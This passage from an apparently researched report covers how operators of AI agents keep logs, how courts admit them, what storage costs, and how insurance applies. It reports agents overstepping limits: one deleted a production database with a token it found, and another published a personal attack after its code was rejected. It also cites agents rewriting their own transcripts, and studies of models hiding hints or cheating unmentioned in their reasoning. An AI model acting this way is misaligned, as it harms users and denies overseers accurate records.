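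| Retention and deletion settings | Whether a missing record counts against the operator | Operator; vendors | Law sets minimum periods in some sectors; mostly argument elsewhere |

**Agent identity and model version.** IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The operator should also record whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user. Railway's audit log contained nothing like this for PocketOS. The model version matters because a plaintiff may be able to show that the same version had already deleted other people's files.

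It is harder to trace which agent did what when agents pass work to each other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) proposes a record that runs from the source data to the effect of the final action, with an entry for each handoff between agents. Without those entries, a log might show that a payment agent used the wrong account number but not which of three earlier agents supplied it.

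**Instructions and configuration.** In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had written and published a personal attack on him after its code was rejected. The agent's operator had reportedly given it broad freedom to find bugs, submit code and blog, and had not read the post beforehand. Yao expects the evidence in such a case to be scattered across configuration files, scheduled tasks, drafts, publication times and records of which model was running. If the configuration had told the agent to ask before publishing, the operator would have a much better defence, and the agent's developer might have to explain why it didn't ask. Keeping a dated copy of each configuration takes little effort, and most software companies already do this for their code.

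**Permissions granted.** As a rule of thumb, IMDA advises that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves, and that operators should clearly record any authority they delegate. A plaintiff can use this record against the operator. If a refund agent had permission to delete customer accounts and didn't need it, the plaintiff has found a breach without reading any transcripts. The record should also show when a user switches the agent to an autonomous mode. Yao argues that a user who knowingly does this may bear more of the blame, though it wouldn't excuse a developer whose agent then made up accusations about someone.

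**Tool calls and their results** are usually the best evidence of causation. Yao suggests four questions that a court could answer from them, and the questions work fairly well on the PocketOS deletion. The first is whether a person had set a goal. Someone had, since the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment. The second is whether a chain of steps connected that goal to the harmful act. The agent went from a credential mismatch to a token in an unrelated file to the delete command, which is a chain, though a strange one. The third is whether the act was within the agent's permissions. The token technically allowed it, but PocketOS had not provided the token for that task. The fourth is whether the agent did something high-risk, such as an irreversible act, without asking for confirmation, and it did.

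A log needs to include the results of tool calls as well as the requests. A request shows only that an agent tried to pay a refund. To prove damage, the plaintiff also needs the result, which shows whether the money left the account.

**Human approvals.** IMDA recommends requiring human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions and checking whether those approvals are meaningful. Its suggestions include tracking how often people overrule the agent and how long they take to respond, which would expose rushed approvals like those at Cigna. An approval record should also include what the employee saw on the screen and when, because a list of names and ticks could hide rushed approvals.

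**Alerts and responses.** The cases against Target, Knight Capital and OpenAI all involve warnings that people missed or dismissed. IMDA would have operators decide in advance how to respond to each type of alert. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one might pause the agent until someone looks at it. For a careful operator, the most valuable part of this record is probably a sentence explaining why someone dismissed an alert. A jury will know that the alert turned out to be right, and a reason written at the time is the best evidence that dismissing it was sensible.

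**Pre-deployment tests.** IMDA's framework describes a test of an internal agent system at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company. A consultancy, Knovel Engineering, used seven accounts with different access rights and asked increasingly indirect questions about information each account was not supposed to see. If such a test finds a leak and the company releases the agent anyway, a later leak would be clearly foreseeable. A clean result is good evidence of care about leaks, but it wouldn't help much if the agent later deleted a file.

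**Incident reports.** California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents, but ordinary operators have no such general duty. An operator that does write a report may not be able to use it at trial. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to let a railway introduce its engineer's statement about a crossing accident as a business record, because the statement was mainly useful for litigation. A plain account written in the same format after every incident is more likely to be admitted than one that lawyers commissioned after a serious loss.

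**Retention and deletion settings.** A dated record of these settings can show that a log was deleted on schedule, before anyone expected a lawsuit. IMDA recommends making records of an agent's failures impossible to delete, so that they remain available for analysis. An operator could follow that advice by deleting ordinary transcripts after 90 days while automatically keeping the records of any run that triggered an alert or a complaint.

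### What operators record now

LangChain, a company that sells tools for building and tracing agents, surveyed 1,340 people in late 2025 for its *State of Agent Engineering*. About 89% said their organisations had some way to observe what their agents did, and 62% said they could inspect individual steps and tool calls. The figures for ordinary businesses are probably lower, because people who follow LangChain are more likely than most to use tracing software.

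Records are also hard to find at the product level. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, by researchers at several universities, examined public information about 30 prominent agents. For many of the business products, the researchers couldn't tell whether customers could monitor individual runs. They also found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the 30. The developers may have run tests without publishing the results, but an operator that bought one of those agents might have had no results to consult before using it.

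A plaintiff could fairly argue from the survey that step-by-step logs are common among companies that build agents, but would have trouble justifying the same claim about retailers that buy them.

### Getting a log into evidence

Before a judge will admit a log at trial, the party offering it has to authenticate it, which means producing enough evidence for a jury to find that the log is what the party says it is. This standard is low, and an employee who knows the system can usually meet it by explaining where the log came from.

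Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9), a party can also authenticate a record by describing the process that produced it and showing that the process gives accurate results. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, examines 19 federal opinions between January 2020 and April 2026 that discuss this rule. The courts found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible in 12 of them. Thirteen mentioned testimony from a witness with knowledge as an alternative or an addition, and the party offering the evidence had relied on Rule 901(b)(9) in only two.

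A written certificate can replace a witness, but a court may reject a vague one. A federal court in Mississippi refused to accept certificates for data on a UPS truck's movements because they didn't address the accuracy of the system that recorded the data. A court in New York found that the government's certificate for spreadsheets of encrypted messages did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability of" the information. An operator's certificate should therefore explain how the agent software writes the log, what the log leaves out and how the copy for court was made.

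The other side may claim that someone altered the log, and a hash makes that easier to check. A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file, and changing even one letter of the file almost always produces a completely different string. If each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, anyone who edits an old entry has to recalculate every later hash. An operator that controls the whole log could still do that, so it should send the latest hash to an outsider every day. Even then, the hash only proves that nobody has changed the entry since the software calculated the hash, so an entry that was false when the agent wrote it will still match.

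The next obstacle is hearsay, an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove what the statement asserts. The federal rule covers statements by people, so courts generally don't apply it to records that a machine creates automatically, such as the time of a payment. But an agent's log also contains things people wrote, including customers' messages and managers' reasons for approving a payment. A plaintiff can normally use a manager's words against the operator because the operator employed the manager, but the operator will find it harder to use them in its own favour.

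The operator would probably rely on the business-records rule, which covers records made around the time of an event by someone with knowledge of it, as a regular practice of the business. The judge can still exclude such a record if the other side shows that it is untrustworthy. Logs of every approval fit the rule well, but an operator that turns on detailed logging only after a customer complains will struggle to show that the logging was a regular practice.

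The law scholar Jeffrey Bellin thinks the hearsay rule should also cover statements made by AI. He points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Under his proposal, a judge would have to find an exception before admitting an AI's statement. This could matter for an agent's message that it had "verified the account number", if the operator offered the message to prove that the agent had done so. It should matter less for the agent's payment command, which is an act and doesn't assert anything.

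### Proposed Rule 707

Federal rule-makers have tried to address a related problem, AI output that resembles an expert's opinion. In August 2025 they published a proposed Rule 707 for comment. The rule would hold such output to the same reliability standard as expert testimony when a party offers it without an expert. The American Bar Association objected that the existing rules already handle sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

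The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules then rewrote the proposal. Under the version in its May 2026 report, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced its output, though in exceptional cases other proof, such as convincing validation tests, might be enough. The committee decided not to publish this version until it had heard from technical experts. The *Texas Law Review* essay estimates that the rule could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest, and even that may be optimistic. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

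Rule 707 would not cover most of an agent's log. It would apply only to output "tantamount to an expert opinion", as Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) puts it, and a record that an agent sent $900 at 2:14 p.m. is not an opinion. The rule could well cover an AI tool's analysis of the log, though. Suppose an operator has a model read 50,000 transcripts and wants to tell the jury that the agent ignored a warning in only 12. The draft's explanatory note suggests the judge consider what records the AI system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce its output. The operator would then need logs of its monitor as well as its agent. An expert who relied on the analysis would face similar questions under the existing rules.

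The committee is also holding in reserve a draft rule on AI fakes. A party that claimed an item was fake would first have to produce actual evidence of fabrication, and the other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The draft covers text as well as the deepfake videos the judges had in mind, so it could apply if an agent rewrote its own transcript, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

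### The agent's written reasoning

Before they act, many agents produce text that looks like thinking. If a log contains "this will probably delete live data, but it is the quickest fix", the plaintiff will want the jury to read it. Such text is better evidence than an explanation the agent gives afterwards, like the "confession" PocketOS's founder obtained. But it may still leave out some of what led to the action, and some developers give operators only a summary of the text.

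Researchers at Anthropic tested how complete a model's written reasoning is in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a hint about the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, it had very likely used the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models are old now, so the exact percentages may not apply to agents that businesses run today.

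Other results are more encouraging. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught 95% of its cheating on coding tasks, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only its actions. However, when they trained a model to stop writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. Later that year, METR found that models nearly always wrote out their use of a hint when the hint was too complicated to use without working through it. Planning a long series of steps, as an agent does, is probably closer to that situation than to answering a multiple-choice quiz.

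An agent's written reasoning is more useful to a court for what it includes than for what it leaves out, provided that nobody, including the agent, has falsified it. If a hiring agent's reasoning mentions that an applicant is 58 and then recommends rejection, that is worth showing to a jury. But age may still have affected the result even if the reasoning never mentions it. A better test of whether it did would be to run 400 applications twice, changing only the age, and compare the scores. That is possible only if someone has recorded the model version and configuration, and the developer still offers that version.

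A record of an agent's reasoning can also help the operator fix the agent. IMDA describes a trial in which an agent helping with applications for social assistance often included personal details it should have left out. Its reasoning sometimes treated these details as relevant and sometimes treated everything it had received as required. With this information, the testers could write more specific instructions.

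### The cost of storage and review

Suppose a company runs 500 agents, and each creates 2,000 log entries a day. If each entry takes up 4 kilobytes, or roughly a page or two of text, that comes to a million entries and 4 gigabytes a day. A year of logs would be about 1.5 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. The total would be larger if the agents often read long documents and the company kept full copies.

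Reading the entries costs more than storing them. The table assumes that cloud storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month, an employee costs $40 an hour and takes ten seconds to read each entry, and an AI monitor costs 20 cents per million tokens. It also assumes that the monitor flags one entry in 10,000, and that an employee spends ten minutes on each alert.

| Task | Approximate yearly cost |
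|---|---|
| Store one full year of logs | $350 |
| Have employees read every entry | $41 million |
| Have employees read a random 1% | $410,000 |
| Have an AI monitor read every entry and employees check its 100 daily alerts | $320,000 |

A company will find it very hard to argue that it couldn't afford $350, though making the logs searchable and secure would cost more. It can reasonably refuse to spend $41 million. The 1% sample is also poor value, because it has a 99% chance of missing any particular harmful entry. It is useful mainly for finding mistakes that the agents make often.

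The company can save a lot by concentrating on the actions that could do the most damage. IMDA suggests prioritizing financial transactions and database changes. Its framework describes how Dayos, a business software company, did something similar with its agent for internal IT requests. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, are easy to reverse, so the agent handles them alone and a reviewer checks a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer must approve the fix. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. A court could easily understand that division, and Dayos would have a written reason for each choice.

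Storage rarely costs enough to justify a short retention period. Keeping three years of this company's logs would cost about $1,050 a year. Existing minimum retention periods include six months for high-risk systems under the AI Act, a year under the payment card standard, and three years or more for stockbrokers. HIPAA requires health organisations to keep certain documentation for six years, although lawyers disagree about whether this includes raw activity logs. People often have between two and six years to sue, depending on the state and the type of claim.

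Privacy law and the burden of discovery are better reasons to delete text early. A company could delete the full text of ordinary runs after 90 days but keep a short entry for each run for several years. The entry might contain the agent's identity, its model version, the tools it used, the amounts it paid and the name of anyone who approved them. These entries would be enough to resolve many questions about causation and damage without preserving what every customer wrote. No court has endorsed this compromise, and it would leave gaps if a dispute depended on the exact words of a conversation.

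### A small firm with one agent

A florist uses one agent to answer questions about opening hours and take orders. It creates 200 log entries a day, or about 290 megabytes a year. A court might expect the florist to leave the supplier's conversation history switched on, save a dated copy of the agent's instructions whenever she changes them, and know how to turn the agent off, but it could hardly expect her to hire a monitoring team. Spending ten minutes a week reading a few conversations would take her about nine hours a year, and she would probably notice if the agent kept promising deliveries on days the shop was closed.

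An owner who lets her agent pay refunds should also limit the size of each payment and compare the daily total with her bank account. How much attention an agent needs depends more on what it can do than on the size of the business. PocketOS was a small company, but its agent could reach a database that other businesses depended on every day. A florist's agent that can only answer questions needs far less attention.

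### Insurance and customer contracts

An insurer can demand records before any court has ruled on them. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard insurance policy forms, introduced optional clauses for general business liability policies that exclude claims arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. These clauses don't require monitoring, but an operator whose policy has one must pay for its agents' mistakes itself or buy separate cover. The seller of that cover can ask what the operator logs and who reads the alerts.

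The Verisk clauses may matter less for office agents than they seem to. General liability policies mostly cover injuries and damage to physical property, which usually doesn't include electronic data. Even without an AI exclusion, PocketOS would probably have needed a cyber or professional liability policy to cover the loss of its data.

Cyber insurance shows how an insurer's question can become a requirement. Many insurers ask applicants whether they use multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. In 2022 Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had answered yes and then suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had used multi-factor authentication only for its firewall, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy as if it had never existed. An operator that tells its insurer "a person reviews every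 serious alert" could lose cover in the same way if nobody does.

Some insurers may offer discounts to operators that keep records. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, has published a standard for agents called AIUC-1 that includes logging, and the company links certification to insurance. Discounts could lead operators to keep logs that negligence law doesn't require. The operator in the Hand test example would buy even the $20,000 log that nobody reads if it lowered the premium by $25,000. But insurers have little history of agent losses to calculate such a discount from, and they may exclude agents from coverage until they have more.

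Large customers can ask for even more specific records. A bank that hires a company to process invoices with an agent might require the company to keep records of the agent's tool calls for a year, report serious failures within 72 hours and let the bank inspect the logs. If the company loses a log, the bank can sue for breach of contract without proving that the company was careless, though it would still have to show how much money the missing log cost it. Card companies used contracts in much the same way to make merchants keep logs.

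Operators need similar terms from their own suppliers, or they may promise records they can't obtain. IMDA advises them to settle each side's obligations on security, performance and data protection in the contract, and to reconsider using the agent if gaps remain. A small operator usually has to accept whatever terms its supplier offers. A bank may be able to negotiate an export of every tool call. Once the supplier has built that feature, it costs little to offer it to its other customers. A plaintiff could then argue, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, that the precaution was cheap and available and the operator never switched it on.
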